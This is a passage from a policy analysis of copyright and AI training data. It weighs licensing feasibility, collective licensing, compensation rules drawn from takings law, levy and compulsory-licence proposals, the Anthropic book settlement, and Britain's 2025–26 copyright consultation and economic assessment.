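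Books are different, though licensing them is still difficult. Meta tried, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. According to the *Kadrey* opinion, the company found that individual authors, rather than publishers, generally held the right to license books for AI training, and that no organisation licensed those rights collectively. Where publishers did hold the right, it often covered only certain regions. Some publishers apparently ignored Meta's approaches, and only one proposed a price.

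Samuelson also notes that authors may own the right but publishers have the digital files, so a developer may need to make deals with both.

These difficulties are real, but Meta's case doesn't clearly show that they were insurmountable, because a company that can get books for free will tend to conclude that negotiating for them is too difficult. In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen, a pirate library, to see whether its books were useful, and planned to license those or similar works if they were. In early 2023, after failing to get licences, it took the question to Mark Zuckerberg and then decided to train on the pirated copies. It gave up on licensing once it had confirmed that LibGen contained most of the books on offer from certain publishers.

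A rough calculation suggests that "licensing is impossible" is close to true of pictures from the open web but doubtful for published books. Suppose that finding and signing up the owner of one title cost $100 in staff time, which is a guess. Doing this for the roughly 500,000 titles in Anthropic's piracy settlement would cost $50 million before any fee, half of what Meta had considered spending. At the same rate, the five billion pictures in LAION-5B would cost $500 billion, and even at $1 each they would cost $5 billion.

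Some of the cost comes from developers' secrecy. Shimel points out that owners can't license a use they don't know about. If developers published searchable lists of their sources, owners could come forward, which is cheaper than looking for them. Developers object that their lists are trade secrets, and Samuelson expects them to resist disclosing individual works.

### The licences so far

The Associated Press licensed part of its news archive to OpenAI in mid-2023, and News Corp, the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde* and the German publisher Axel Springer later made their own deals. Jurcys and Fenwick counted about 280 agreements, including these and Perplexity's deal with Gannett, which covers more than 200 local newspapers.

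Sag gives two good reasons not to read too much into that number. Some of the deals are mainly for fetching current articles to answer users' questions, not for training. And Reddit, which has sold access to its posts, doesn't own the copyright in them. He also thinks the owners who can make deals don't have enough text. He and the law professor Peter Yu calculate that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write as much as Meta used to train Llama 3. Sag concludes that developers couldn't build the most advanced models from licensed and public-domain works alone.

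*Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* (Stratton, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Stratton, who has worked at the Association of American Publishers, argues that licensing professionally published work is manageable and affordable, and that developers skipped it to get to market sooner. Sag and Stratton are mostly discussing different material. Sag is probably right about the web as a whole, and Stratton about books and journals. Newspapers can't supply 15 trillion tokens, but they don't need to, because a developer could license the professional work and argue for an exception covering the rest.

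Licensing is easiest where the developer already has an account for every creator. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) built a theoretical model of such a developer, a platform resembling a stock-photo site. The platform trains its own image generator on its members' pictures. It either requires them to allow this as a condition of selling there, or pays them and lets them decline. In the main version of the model, the AI's quality and price were the same either way, so paying creators did not reduce the AI's value to the public.

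In the model, paying artists for training data had side effects. The platform no longer needed to protect the weaker artist's sales to keep her on the site, so it raised the price of human-made pictures, and she lost all her customers to the AI. She still ended up better off, because she earned more from supplying training data than she had from selling pictures, but buyers ended up worse off. The model is algebra with two hypothetical artists, not a forecast, and it doesn't cover owners whom a developer can't find.

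### Collective licensing

Collective licensing is the usual answer when there are too many owners to negotiate with individually. Songwriters, for example, join a society such as ASCAP, which sells radio stations one licence for all its members' songs and shares out the money. Gervais and Finlay (2026) argue in *Collective Management* that such societies are uniquely equipped to do the same for AI. Their paper was published by the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) describes new AI licences from societies in Sweden, Britain and the United States, but notes that such licensing remains rare in the European Union.

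Sag thinks a collecting society for AI training would fail because nobody can reliably trace which works influenced a model's answer. ASCAP can pay according to how often songs are played, but an AI society would have no similar count, so he expects it to pay the big owners and almost nobody else. This is a real problem, but a society could pay for inclusion instead of influence, for example by the length of each work in the training set, if developers disclosed what they had used. That method would be crude, but people already accept many crude licensing schemes.

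Membership is a bigger problem, because a voluntary society can license only what its members own, and the owners whom developers can't trace are the least likely to join. Some countries allow extended collective licensing, which lets a society also license the works of non-members who don't object. Wolters Kluwer lists several unsolved problems with using it across the EU, including whether the licence would cover passages a model reproduces as well as the copying done in training. The International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research group, accepts that pooling rights would reduce the cost of licensing but thinks significant hurdles would remain.

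Samuelson's 2026 paper on collective licensing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* concludes that large publishers may well negotiate their own licences, but that individual authors face such high transaction costs that collective licensing isn't feasible without some intervention, according to the summary in *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to the journal's special feature on law and AI. The interventions she considers include payments set by statute and levies on companies that sell AI products. The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) similarly warns that relying on a licensing market alone could make clearing rights expensive and leave too little training data.

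This supports overriding consent for some works, but not for all of them. On Samuelson's account, the market can work for big publishers but fails for scattered individuals. A rule that fitted the evidence would require developers to get consent from big publishers but let them use individuals' work without it, perhaps in return for payment. That would be awkward, because the owners with the least power would lose the right to refuse while News Corp kept it. Eminent domain has long had the same fault, including when it was used against tenants and small owners in Southwest Washington, D.C.

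Transaction costs also fall as the tools improve. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* describes Real Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a website state its terms for AI companies in a form their software can read. A linked organisation negotiates for the publishers and collects royalties. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents bargain on behalf of creators and developers, so that deals too small to justify a lawyer's time could still happen. They admit that the agents might collude or fail to coordinate, and want human supervision. If the proposal worked, it would weaken one of the best excuses for not asking creators for consent, which is that negotiating with them costs too much.

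### Would licensing entrench the largest firms?

Even if licensing is possible, it might leave the public with fewer AI companies. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) predicts that a few large publishers will control the supply of content and a few large AI firms will control the demand. Smaller creators' work may be just as valuable for training, but it is harder to track and license, so the deals leave them out. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* warns that full licensing could similarly favour a few rich institutions in science. If this happened, the attributable benefit would include avoiding the higher prices and lost variety that came from requiring consent.

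Licence fees would be a minor barrier to building the most powerful general models, because computing already costs so much that any start-up able to pay for the chips could also pay for the books. Meta's $100 million budget for books was tiny compared with the $460 billion to $1.4 trillion it expected generative AI to earn over ten years. But for a university laboratory or a company building a small specialist model, a few million dollars in fees could well decide whether the project goes ahead.

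Free copying hasn't produced a competitive market so far, and legal uncertainty also hurts small firms. Ross closed because of a lawsuit, while Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and stay in business. A small company might prefer a known price to a legal defence that takes years to win.

The form of the licence probably matters more than whether there is one. An exclusive deal between a big publisher and a big AI company shuts out everyone else, but a standard licence with lower fees for small buyers would be open to anyone. ProMarket complains about the lack of standardised access, which a legislature could address by requiring owners who license to one developer to license to others on similar terms. Owners would have less freedom to choose between buyers, but they could still refuse them all.

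## If the use is allowed, what is owed to the creators?

Getting consent for every picture on the open web is nearly impossible, though getting it for published books is much easier. If a court or legislature lets developers train on creative work without consent, the developers might still owe money for using it. Judges considered a similar problem over a century ago in a case about a ship and a dock.

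### Using someone's property and paying for it

In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm made it impossible for tugs to tow the ship away. The crew kept it tied to the dock, replacing each rope as it wore through, and the waves threw the hull against the dock, causing $500 of damage. In *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the crew had shown good seamanship, but it made the ship's owners pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owners' expense. The court wrote that a starving man may take food without guilt but ought to pay for it once he can.

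So the crew did nothing wrong and needed nobody's permission, but the ship's owners still had to pay for the damage. An AI developer that says it had to copy books is also claiming necessity, but its claim is weaker because it had years to plan and faced no emergency. The judges added that if the ropes had simply snapped and the ship had drifted into another dock, its owners would have owed nothing. In a dissent, Judge Lewis argued that the damage was an accident and that a careful captain shouldn't have to pay for storm damage. Developers can't use his argument, because they train models deliberately.

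In *Vincent*, the dock's owners received the cost of the damage but no part of the value of the ship. Under the same rule, a novelist would receive little money if copying her book did her little harm.

In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court considered who should bear the cost of something that benefits the public. A shipbuilder had defaulted on a contract for eleven navy boats without paying its suppliers. Under Maine law the suppliers had liens, which let them seize the boats and materials to recover what they were owed. The government took ten unfinished hulls and the materials, which made the liens worthless because nobody can enforce a lien against government property. The Court held that this was a taking. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Fifth Amendment bars the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public as a whole ought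 to share.

In *Armstrong*, nobody knew what the suppliers' liens on the boats had been worth. The builder had spent about $198,000 on the boats, and the government had first claim to about $141,000 of whatever they sold for, so the suppliers may or may not have recovered anything. The justices accepted that the liens were difficult to value and sent the case back for a lower court to value them. Developers often say that nobody can work out what one book contributes to a model, and they may be right, but a similar difficulty didn't excuse the government from paying in *Armstrong*.

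*Armstrong* binds governments, so creators can only argue by analogy to it. The analogy fits some creators better than others. Hundreds of millions of people have posted something online that a developer copied, and many of them now use AI. Someone who wrote three restaurant reviews and gets a free chatbot in return isn't bearing a public burden alone. A novelist or news photographer who supplied years of paid work has a much better claim.

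*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gave lawyers the standard vocabulary for separating consent from payment. A property rule protects something if anyone who wants it must buy it at a price the owner accepts. A liability rule protects it if someone may take it without the owner's agreement by paying a price that outsiders set. Both rules can protect the same house. A neighbour who wants it must persuade the owner to sell, but the government can take it by eminent domain, with compensation.

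The article's best-known example is a park. A thousand people each own a plot that is worth $8,000 to them, or $8 million in all, and the residents of a nearby town would pay a total of $10 million to have the land as a park. Everyone could gain from a sale. But if enough owners demand more than $10,000, hoping for a bigger share of the $2 million difference, the town gives up. A liability rule lets the town take the land and pay for it. But an official then decides what each plot is worth, and an owner who would have asked for more has no remedy.

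| Rule for AI training | Can a developer copy despite a refusal? | What does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent required (property rule) | No | Whatever the owner agrees to |
| Statutory licence (liability rule) | Yes | A price that outsiders set |
| Fair use | Yes | Nothing |

The difficulty of finding and bargaining with authors is a reason to move from the first row to the second, but not to the third.

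The size of the public gain doesn't justify the third row either, as the law professor Frank Michelman pointed out in the 1960s. Paying the losers uses up nearly all of a project's gains when those gains barely exceed the losses, but when the gains are enormous, the winners can pay and still keep most of them. Yet a judge who only weighs gains against losses will excuse payment when the gains are enormous, which is when payment is easiest. Judges who weigh public benefit under the fourth fair use factor run the same risk. Larger promised benefits strengthen an AI company's case for being allowed to proceed, but weaken its case for not paying.

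Michelman proposed that the public should compensate the losers when settlement costs are lower than the demoralization costs that compensation would prevent. Settlement costs are the expense of finding the losers, valuing their losses and paying them. Demoralization costs are the distress of people who get nothing, the fear of others who could be next, and the work that both groups stop doing as a result.

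There is plenty of evidence that creators are distressed. Pasquale and Sun (2024) report in *Consent and Compensation* that over 15,000 writers signed a letter demanding consent and payment, and that 90% of authors in one survey thought developers should pay them. There is much less evidence that writers are giving up writing. People also write for reasons other than money, so the loss of new work could be smaller than the anger suggests.

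### The case for paying nothing

Developers and their defenders have three main arguments against payment, apart from the claim that fair use already settles the matter.

**One view is that creators lose nothing**, since an author whose book is copied still has it and can still sell it. On this view, paying her would be a windfall because she has no loss to compensate. Pasquale and Sun reply with the doctrine of unjust enrichment, under which a person shouldn't keep a benefit gained unfairly at someone else's expense. Because the doctrine is based on the copier's gain, it can apply even where the owner's loss is small.

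People often benefit from one another without owing anything. A restaurant next to a theatre makes money from the theatre's audience and pays the theatre nothing. An AI developer, however, copies the work itself, and copyright lets authors control copying. The unjust enrichment argument is therefore strongest for people who already think that authors have, or should have, a say over training, and it won't persuade someone who thinks that training resembles the restaurant's case.

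Pamela Samuelson, whom Pasquale and Sun quote, expects that payments to individuals "would likely be very modest". Pasquale and Sun reply that a single $5 million levy on OpenAI would come to at least $25 for each of the nearly 200,000 titles in Books3, a collection of pirated books. A $50 million levy on Microsoft, which was entitled to up to 49% of the profits of an OpenAI subsidiary, would come to $250 a title and take less than a thousandth of Microsoft's 2023 net income. Other companies would pay too, perhaps every year.

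The arithmetic is right, but books are the most favourable example. If the same $50 million went to the owners of the five billion pictures in LAION-5B, they would receive one cent per picture. The objection holds for most of the open web, but not for books and probably not for news or recorded music.

**Collecting and paying would cost too much.** Sending someone a cent costs more than a cent, and even for larger sums, somebody has to check who owns each work, settle disputes, and find creators who have moved or the heirs of those who have died. Pasquale and Sun argue that a levy would be worthwhile even if the money couldn't be divided fairly, because a company that did wrong should lose some of what it gained. They compare this to class actions, which can deter wrongdoing even when the victims receive little.

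That argument doesn't work once the law allows the use, because there is no wrong to deter. A legislature that permits training needs to show that the money will benefit the people it is meant for. Where the money can't reach them at a reasonable cost, the legislature would do better to exempt those works or support creative work in some other way.

### Three ways to set the amount

Lawyers could base the payment on what the owner lost, on what a licence would sell for, or on what the developer gained. These measures produce very different amounts.

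**The owner's loss** is the measure in *Vincent* and, in principle, in eminent domain. Justice Holmes wrote in a 1910 case that the question is what the owner has lost, not what the taker has gained. For most individual works, the loss from training looks small, and nobody has reliably measured it. A developer that pirated a book clearly avoided buying one copy, but the bigger losses come from competition with AI, and many of those would have happened even if the developer had trained only on other people's work. A strict loss measure would therefore leave out most of what worries creators.

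Courts compensate landowners at **market value**. *Taking Compensation Private* (2006) calls this a basic flaw in the law, because the Constitution in principle requires payment for the owner's full loss. The market price omits whatever the owner alone values. For example, Wilhelmina Dery had lived in her New London house since 1918, and no buyer would have paid extra for that.

Some states have tried to correct this by adding a bonus. Michigan's 2006 constitutional amendment entitles owners to at least 125% of market value when the government takes their main home. Property scholar Brian Angelo Lee (2016) objects that such bonuses pay the rich more than the poor for losses that matter equally to both. A 25% bonus gives the owner of a million-dollar house $250,000 and the owner of a $100,000 house only $25,000, although she may be just as attached to her home.

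Authors who object to AI on principle lose the right to refuse when their work is used without consent. A payment based on sales would give a bestselling novelist far more than a poet for the same loss, and perhaps neither would think the money made up for it. Letting people opt out would protect objectors better than extra payment. It would also take little from developers, since a model can do without any one author's work.

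Another problem with market value in AI training is that the price of a licence depends on the law. A licence is worth nothing if developers can train without permission, and whatever they will pay if the law requires permission. This circularity is why Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost licence fees as a harm.

The reasoning is no longer circular once a legislature has decided that developers owe something. Officials can then ask what a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed if the seller had a right to payment. But the actual deals they would use as evidence are still distorted. Suppose a licence for a book would be worth $5,000 if the law clearly required one, and both sides think there is an even chance that a court will call training fair use. They might settle on about $2,500. Deals made after the legislature acts are even worse evidence, because no developer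 will pay more than the official rate when it can use the work at that rate anyway.

The rules for valuing land would weaken authors' position further. Courts exclude any increase in a property's value caused by the government's own project, so a farmer whose land is taken for a highway doesn't get a higher price because the highway is coming. Before developers began training generative models, almost nobody paid for the right to train on a novel, so a court that applied the land rule literally could value that right at zero. Eminent domain law gives creators a good argument for compensation, but its usual method of setting the amount wouldn't help them much.

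**A share of the gain** answers creators' most common complaint, that companies are getting rich from their work. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think that when training was unlawful, courts may have to take away developers' gains and in some cases extend the remedy to the model itself. A legislature that permits training would presumably take a smaller share of the gains.

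It is hard to decide how much of the gain is due to the works. Pasquale and Sun suggest starting from the three main inputs to a model: skilled staff, computing equipment and data. Policymakers might conclude that the data as a whole is worth at least as much as either of the others, and set the levy accordingly. This is simple but hard to defend. A house needs both nails and land, but a builder doesn't pay as much for the nails, and a good deal of training data is public-domain or was never anyone's livelihood. Anthropic's spending commitments of about $895 billion are mostly for computing, so treating data equally would also mean that one company owed hundreds of billions of dollars. Pasquale and Sun allow for a smaller percentage, and also suggest a share of revenue, such as 5% from a company that earns $10 billion a year, which would raise $500 million. Legislators would have to bargain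 over the percentage, as they do over tax rates, because no formula determines it.

### How pesticide makers and musicians get paid

For decades, two American schemes have let people use others' work without consent if they pay for it. The schemes set the price in different ways.

The pesticide law behind *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* leaves the price to the companies and their arbitrators. For a new active ingredient, the current rules work roughly like this:

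1. A company tests its product and submits the safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency. For ten years, the agency may not rely on that data to approve a rival's product unless the company agrees.
2. From then until fifteen years after the submission, a rival may rely on the data without permission, but it has to offer to pay.
3. If the two companies can't agree on the amount, either can start binding arbitration, and the courts will overturn the result only in rare cases such as fraud.
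4. An owner that refuses to take part loses its claim to the money. A rival that refuses loses its approval.
5. After fifteen years, anyone can rely on the data for free.

The company can therefore refuse use of its data at first (a property rule), later can only demand payment (a liability rule), and finally has no claim. The same sequence might suit AI training. Newspaper articles are worth most when they are new, so a law could require consent for recent work and only payment for older work. For data like the company's, Congress gave the arbitrators no formula for setting the payment. In one early case, they awarded the data's owner half the cost of producing the data plus a royalty on the rival's sales.

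Arbitration works for pesticides because there are few companies, and the agency knows whose data supports each product. A million authors can't each arbitrate against a dozen AI developers, and they usually don't know which developers used their books.

Music is closer in scale. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that the perforated paper rolls in player pianos were not copies of the songs they played, so the manufacturers owed composers nothing. The next year Congress gave composers a right over mechanical copies. But it worried that one large manufacturer would buy up all the songs, so it required composers who had licensed one manufacturer to license the others too, at two cents a copy.

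Under the modern rules, a songwriter can refuse to let anyone make the first recording of a song. Once a recording is on sale with their permission, any other musician may release a version by giving notice and paying the official rate, as long as it keeps the basic melody. Three Copyright Royalty Judges set the rates every five years, trying to match what a willing buyer and seller would agree on. The rate for a CD or download is now a little over thirteen cents a song. Streaming services pay songwriters and music publishers a share of revenue, at a headline rate of about 15%.

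In 2018 Congress let streaming services buy one blanket licence for all songs, and a non-profit body, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, now collects the money and works out who wrote what. When the collective began, the services handed over about $424 million in royalties that they had not matched to an owner. This supports both sides of the argument about AI, because the services could pay without identifying every owner, but years of royalties had piled up without reaching the people who had earned them. Songs are also much easier to track than training data, because a service counts every play.

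A levy avoids tracking. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 put a charge on digital recorders and blank discs because Congress expected people to copy music with them. According to Pasquale and Sun, the charge was 2% of a recorder's wholesale price, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8, and 3% of the price of the blank media. The money went to artists, publishers and others in the industry. But Congress had defined the devices so narrowly that in 1999 an appeals court held that a portable MP3 player wasn't covered, because it copied music from a computer. Most later copying took place outside the scheme. An AI levy tied to a particular way of training could become useless just as quickly, so there is good reason to base it on revenue.

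### Proposals for AI training

Pasquale and Sun propose a levy combined with a right to opt out. A central authority would charge AI companies, starting with the largest, and share the money among owners whose works the companies had used without a licence. The charge could depend on the collections a company used, its spending, its subscriptions or its revenue. A company that had licensed part of its data would get a discount, and one that had licensed everything would pay nothing. Universities and very small firms might pay little or nothing. This is a sensible answer to the Justice Department's worry that payment would leave only a few rich companies able to compete.

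The opt-out is narrow, because owners could use it only after documenting that the system had produced output infringing their copyright. Pasquale and Sun rely on the opt-out to keep the levy fair, saying that owners who think it is too low can withdraw and seek a better deal. But a novelist whose books were used in training and never reproduced in recognisable form couldn't withdraw. For most owners, the scheme would in practice be a compulsory licence. Pasquale and Sun also leave open how to divide the money. An equal payment for each work is easy to administer, but owners of long or authoritative works will want more.

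In December 2025, Pasquale and colleagues proposed a "learnright," under which Congress would give copyright owners a new exclusive right to license AI training. Developers would need permission whatever the courts decided about fair use, and they would negotiate prices with copyright owners. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the learnright is a property rule, unlike the levy, which is a liability rule. It would avoid official prices and protect people who object on principle, but developers would again have to find millions of owners. Its supporters expect the market to deal with that problem, which seems plausible for publishers and record companies but optimistic for other owners.

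India's government has considered the opposite approach. In December 2025 a committee of its industry department published a working paper proposing a single mandatory licence:

1. Developers could train on any copyrighted work that they had accessed lawfully, and owners could not refuse.
2. A developer would pay nothing until it began to earn money from its system, and after that a percentage of its worldwide revenue.
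3. A committee appointed by the government would set the percentage.
4. One non-profit body, made up of organisations that represent copyright owners, would collect the money and distribute it. Owners who belonged to no organisation could register their works to claim a share.

The committee also wanted developers to pay for training they had already done. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, dissented and preferred an exception for text and data mining with a right to opt out. The paper was a draft for public comment, and India's parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act before anyone owed a royalty.

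The plan requires payment but not consent, which makes it the closest of these proposals to eminent domain. Charging developers only once they have revenue protects start-ups, and a single collector saves developers from negotiating. The plan's weakest point is probably that it bases payment on worldwide revenue. If ten countries each took 2%, a developer would owe a fifth of its revenue, and some of those countries would be charging for sales that had nothing to do with them. India would also remove the right to refuse even from large publishers that developers could easily contact.

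Individual payments can't reach owners whom nobody can find. For their work, *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national public trust that would collect data from the internet, license it to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue, and use the money for purposes such as grants to artists. It cites Canada's levy on cassettes and CDs as a precedent. Developers' payments would grow as AI replaced more human work, because their revenue would rise. However, the trust would need enough power to stop developers from collecting the data themselves, and the artists who won grants might not be the ones whose work developers had used.

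A tax could raise money without a trust or licence. Faivre and Cen note that people may not agree soon on whether training is fair use, whereas governments already know how to collect taxes. Congress can also use a procedure called budget reconciliation to pass tax laws with a simple majority, while most other bills need more votes in the Senate. A tax could support creators even if the courts decided that developers owed them nothing. But because the tax would be a political choice rather than repayment of a debt, a later Congress could spend the money on something else.

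### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the largest sum in any of the training disputes, and people often treat it as the price of training on books. The settlement covers about 500,000 titles, or about $3,000 per title before legal fees, and an author usually has to share that with a publisher. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that a judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

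The settlement paid for pirated copies, not for training, which Judge Alsup had already ruled was fair use. It gave the company no licence for future training and left out most of the more than seven million pirated copies, largely because it covered only books that met conditions such as timely registration with the Copyright Office. The $3,000 a work reflects the risk of a trial at which damages would have started at $750 a work and could have reached $150,000, so it is a poor guide to how much the books added to Claude.

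Still, the same 500,000 titles are useful for comparing the three measures. The table assumes a copy of each book costs $20. For market value, it uses the terms HarperCollins offered some of its authors in 2024, $5,000 a title for three years of training, split between author and publisher. For a share of the gain, it applies Pasquale and Sun's 5% to the $17 billion Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026.

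| Basis of payment | Total for 500,000 titles | Per title |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's loss: the sale of one copy | $10 million | $20 |
| Market value: a three-year licence | $2.5 billion | $5,000 |
| Share of the gain: 5% of one quarter's revenue | $850 million | $1,700 |
| *Bartz* settlement, for piracy | $1.5 billion | $3,000 |

The highest figure is 250 times the lowest, so the choice of measure matters far more than the precision of the calculation. Each figure also favors one side. HarperCollins chose the titles, and a developer would be unlikely to pay as much per title for half a million books, many of them obscure. The 5% share would have to cover newspapers, pictures, code and everything else in the training data. If it all went to books but was divided among the seven million pirated copies instead of 500,000 titles, it would come to about $121 a copy for the quarter.

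The settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's present revenue. That comparison makes creators' complaints look slightly stronger than they are, because the company has grown so fast. In the third quarter of 2025, when it agreed to the deal, its revenue was $1.4 billion, less than the settlement. A 5% levy would be a heavier burden over time, since two quarters at the present rate would cost more than the whole settlement. Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and a levy of $850 million would have more than doubled it. Companies pay for electricity and chips even when they make a loss, so a loss doesn't excuse them from paying for books. But Anthropic's loss does suggest that a high rate, set suddenly, could do some of the damage that developers predict.

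### When payment leads to more displacement

Paying creators for training data can also change what they do for a living. In the model of a stock-photo site that Luo and colleagues built, paying for data leads the platform to raise the price of human pictures until the weaker of two artists sells nothing. Putting the paper's own example values into its formulas shows how large the change can be:

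| | Without payment for data | With payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who choose the AI | 60% | 92.5% |
| Buyers who choose the better artist | 35% | 7.5% |
| Buyers who choose the weaker artist | 5% | 0% |
| Price of human pictures (model units) | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI pictures (model units) | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The AI is equally good in both columns. Without payment, the platform has to keep human pictures cheap enough for the weaker artist to cover her costs, or she would leave and take her pictures out of the training data. In this example, payment raises her income almost fifteenfold and more than doubles the better artist's. The platform makes less profit, and buyers lose almost all the benefit they got from cheap human pictures. The total gain to everyone still rises, because more buyers get a picture that matches their taste.

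The result depends on some strong assumptions:

- **Artists can take their data with them.** This fits a platform that must renew its licences or needs a steady supply of new pictures. If it can keep the old pictures for ever, an artist's departure costs it less, and it has less reason to protect her sales even without paying for data.
- **The AI is nearly effortless to use.** Buyers get exactly what they want without any trouble. If writing good prompts takes enough effort, the weaker artist starts selling again.
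- **The AI is worthless without the artists.** An AI trained on neither artist's work earns the platform nothing, because buyers can use a general AI elsewhere.
- **One company sets both prices.** The platform decides what human and AI pictures cost.

The companies in the main lawsuits don't fit this description. OpenAI doesn't set the price of novels, and it didn't need to keep any novelist in business to go on using books it had already copied. So payment from OpenAI would not remove any protection authors now have. The model's warning does apply to sites such as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock, which sell human-made pictures next to AI ones.

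Luo and colleagues also compare two ways to divide the AI revenue between the two artists. They first assume an equal split. When they instead pay each artist according to how much her work improves the AI, the same number of buyers switch to AI, but money moves from the weaker artist to the better one. If the weaker artist's pictures add very little, her payment may no longer cover her costs. Equal payments keep her on the platform as a supplier of data, even though nobody buys her pictures. That could be enough if a law aims to protect creators' incomes, but keeping people buying human work would take more than a royalty.

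## What have governments required before allowing training without consent?

A legislature can let developers train on creative work without consent by passing a law that sets the conditions and the payment, as it does when it authorises a taking of private property. The European Union, Japan and Singapore already have laws that allow such training, though none of them requires payment. India has proposed one that does. In 2025 Australia decided against allowing training without consent, but it has since begun to reconsider. Britain went furthest in examining whether the promised benefits would be real.

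Under international treaties, most countries have agreed to create exceptions to copyright only for certain special cases, and only where the exception doesn't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Lawyers call this the three-step test. As written, it is stricter than *Kelo*, because two of the steps concern the owner's loss and none covers the size of the public's gain. The British Copyright Council argued that a general exception for AI training would fail every step, though the countries that already have such exceptions signed the same treaties.

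### Britain's preferred option

In Britain, a developer who copies a work to train a commercial model generally needs permission. Since 2014 the law has had an exception for data mining (using software to find patterns in large amounts of material), but only for non-commercial research. On 17 December 2024 the government opened a ten-week consultation on four options:

- **No change**, with permission still needed in most cases.
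- **Licences in every case**, with a duty on developers to disclose what they had used, and possibly with the same rules for models trained abroad and sold in Britain.
- **A broad exception**, allowing data mining for any purpose, including AI training, with no right to refuse.
- **An exception with an opt-out**, allowing data mining for any purpose unless the owner had objected in a form that software could read.

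Ministers preferred the opt-out. They wanted developers to have lawful access to large amounts of online material, which they hoped would attract AI training to Britain, and owners to keep control of their work. They promised to go ahead only if they were confident the plan would achieve both aims.

Of the 10,112 replies sent through the online form, 88% wanted licences in every case, 7% wanted no change to the law and 3% wanted the opt-out, according to the UK science department's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025). The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added the preferences of people who had replied by email. Support for licences in every case fell to 81%, support for no change rose to 10%, and support for the opt-out stayed at 3%. The gap between the first two options is smaller than these figures suggest, because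 many people who asked for licences in every case were happy with the existing law and mainly wanted developers to disclose their sources.

More than 3,000 replies used campaigners' templates, and people who use chatbots but own no copyrights had little reason to respond. Many developers also disliked the plan, which is more telling. OpenAI, Anthropic and a group representing British start-ups argued for an exception without an opt-out. Developers feared that too many copyright owners would opt out, while creators worried that not enough would manage to do so.

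### The assessment that Parliament required

The dispute reached Parliament during debate on a data bill. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025 and gave ministers nine months to report (Wilkins 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). Section 135 required them to assess the economic impact of each of the four options on copyright owners and on people who develop or use AI, including individuals and small businesses. Section 136 required a report with proposals on access to data, disclosure, technical tools, licensing and enforcement.

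Ministers published both documents on 18 March 2026. The economic assessment, the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contains some large numbers:

| What officials estimated | Figure |
|---|---|
| Extra output in 2030 if businesses across the economy adopt AI | £55–140 billion |
| Output of Britain's AI sector | £12 billion in 2024, £20–90 billion in 2030 |
| Output of the creative industries | £146 billion in 2024, of which £62 billion was software and IT |
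| Gain or loss from any of the four options | No figure |

The last row covers what Parliament had asked about. The officials wrote that they had not put a money value on any option's costs or benefits, and they did not recommend an option. The £55–140 billion is the benefit of AI as a whole, and British firms could get much of it by using models that companies had trained in America. That range is well below the £400 billion that Google had suggested to a parliamentary committee, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

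The assessment is more useful on whether copyright is holding back British AI. Officials knew of no leading general-purpose model trained in a British data centre. British companies produced about 11% of the world's notable models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24, and none in 2025. Officials thought copyright was probably one barrier, but that energy costs and a shortage of computing power could also explain the decline. Start-ups thinking of leaving the country named funding as a reason more often than regulation. Only about 1% of businesses told the national statistics office that copyright-related legal risks were stopping or delaying their use of AI.

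That last figure allows a very rough estimate of what an exception would be worth. If the affected businesses accounted for 1% of the gain from adopting AI, and an exception removed the obstacle completely, the exception would be worth £0.6–1.4 billion in 2030. Unlike the figure for AI as a whole, this is an estimate of the policy's effect. But it leaves out the companies that build AI, which have more to gain from an exception, and firms may not know which legal risks they face. A Microsoft-funded survey found that 39% of the firms already doing data mining saw legal risk as a barrier to adopting more AI, though it didn't separate copyright from other law.

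The officials also found little evidence of what would happen if Britain instead required licences for every model on sale. Developers might pay British authors or withhold their products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept one of its Llama models out of the EU. One think tank predicted that such a rule would seriously slow the use of AI, while another expected adoption to continue whatever Britain decided.

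### What Britain decided

Ministers dropped the opt-out as their preferred option. They also declined to pursue the broad exception or to change the rules for models trained abroad, and said they would not intervene in the licensing market while they gathered evidence.

They did keep open the idea of an exception limited to particular uses, such as scientific research or online safety. Lawmakers could write it to let a laboratory copy papers to look for new drugs, but not let a company copy songs to build a program that competes with songwriters. It would permit only the copying that serves the promised benefit, whereas under the other exceptions, promised medical benefits help to justify copying for any purpose. But it wouldn't cover general-purpose models, which now produce some of the most impressive research, so the companies that train them would have to rely on other countries' laws.

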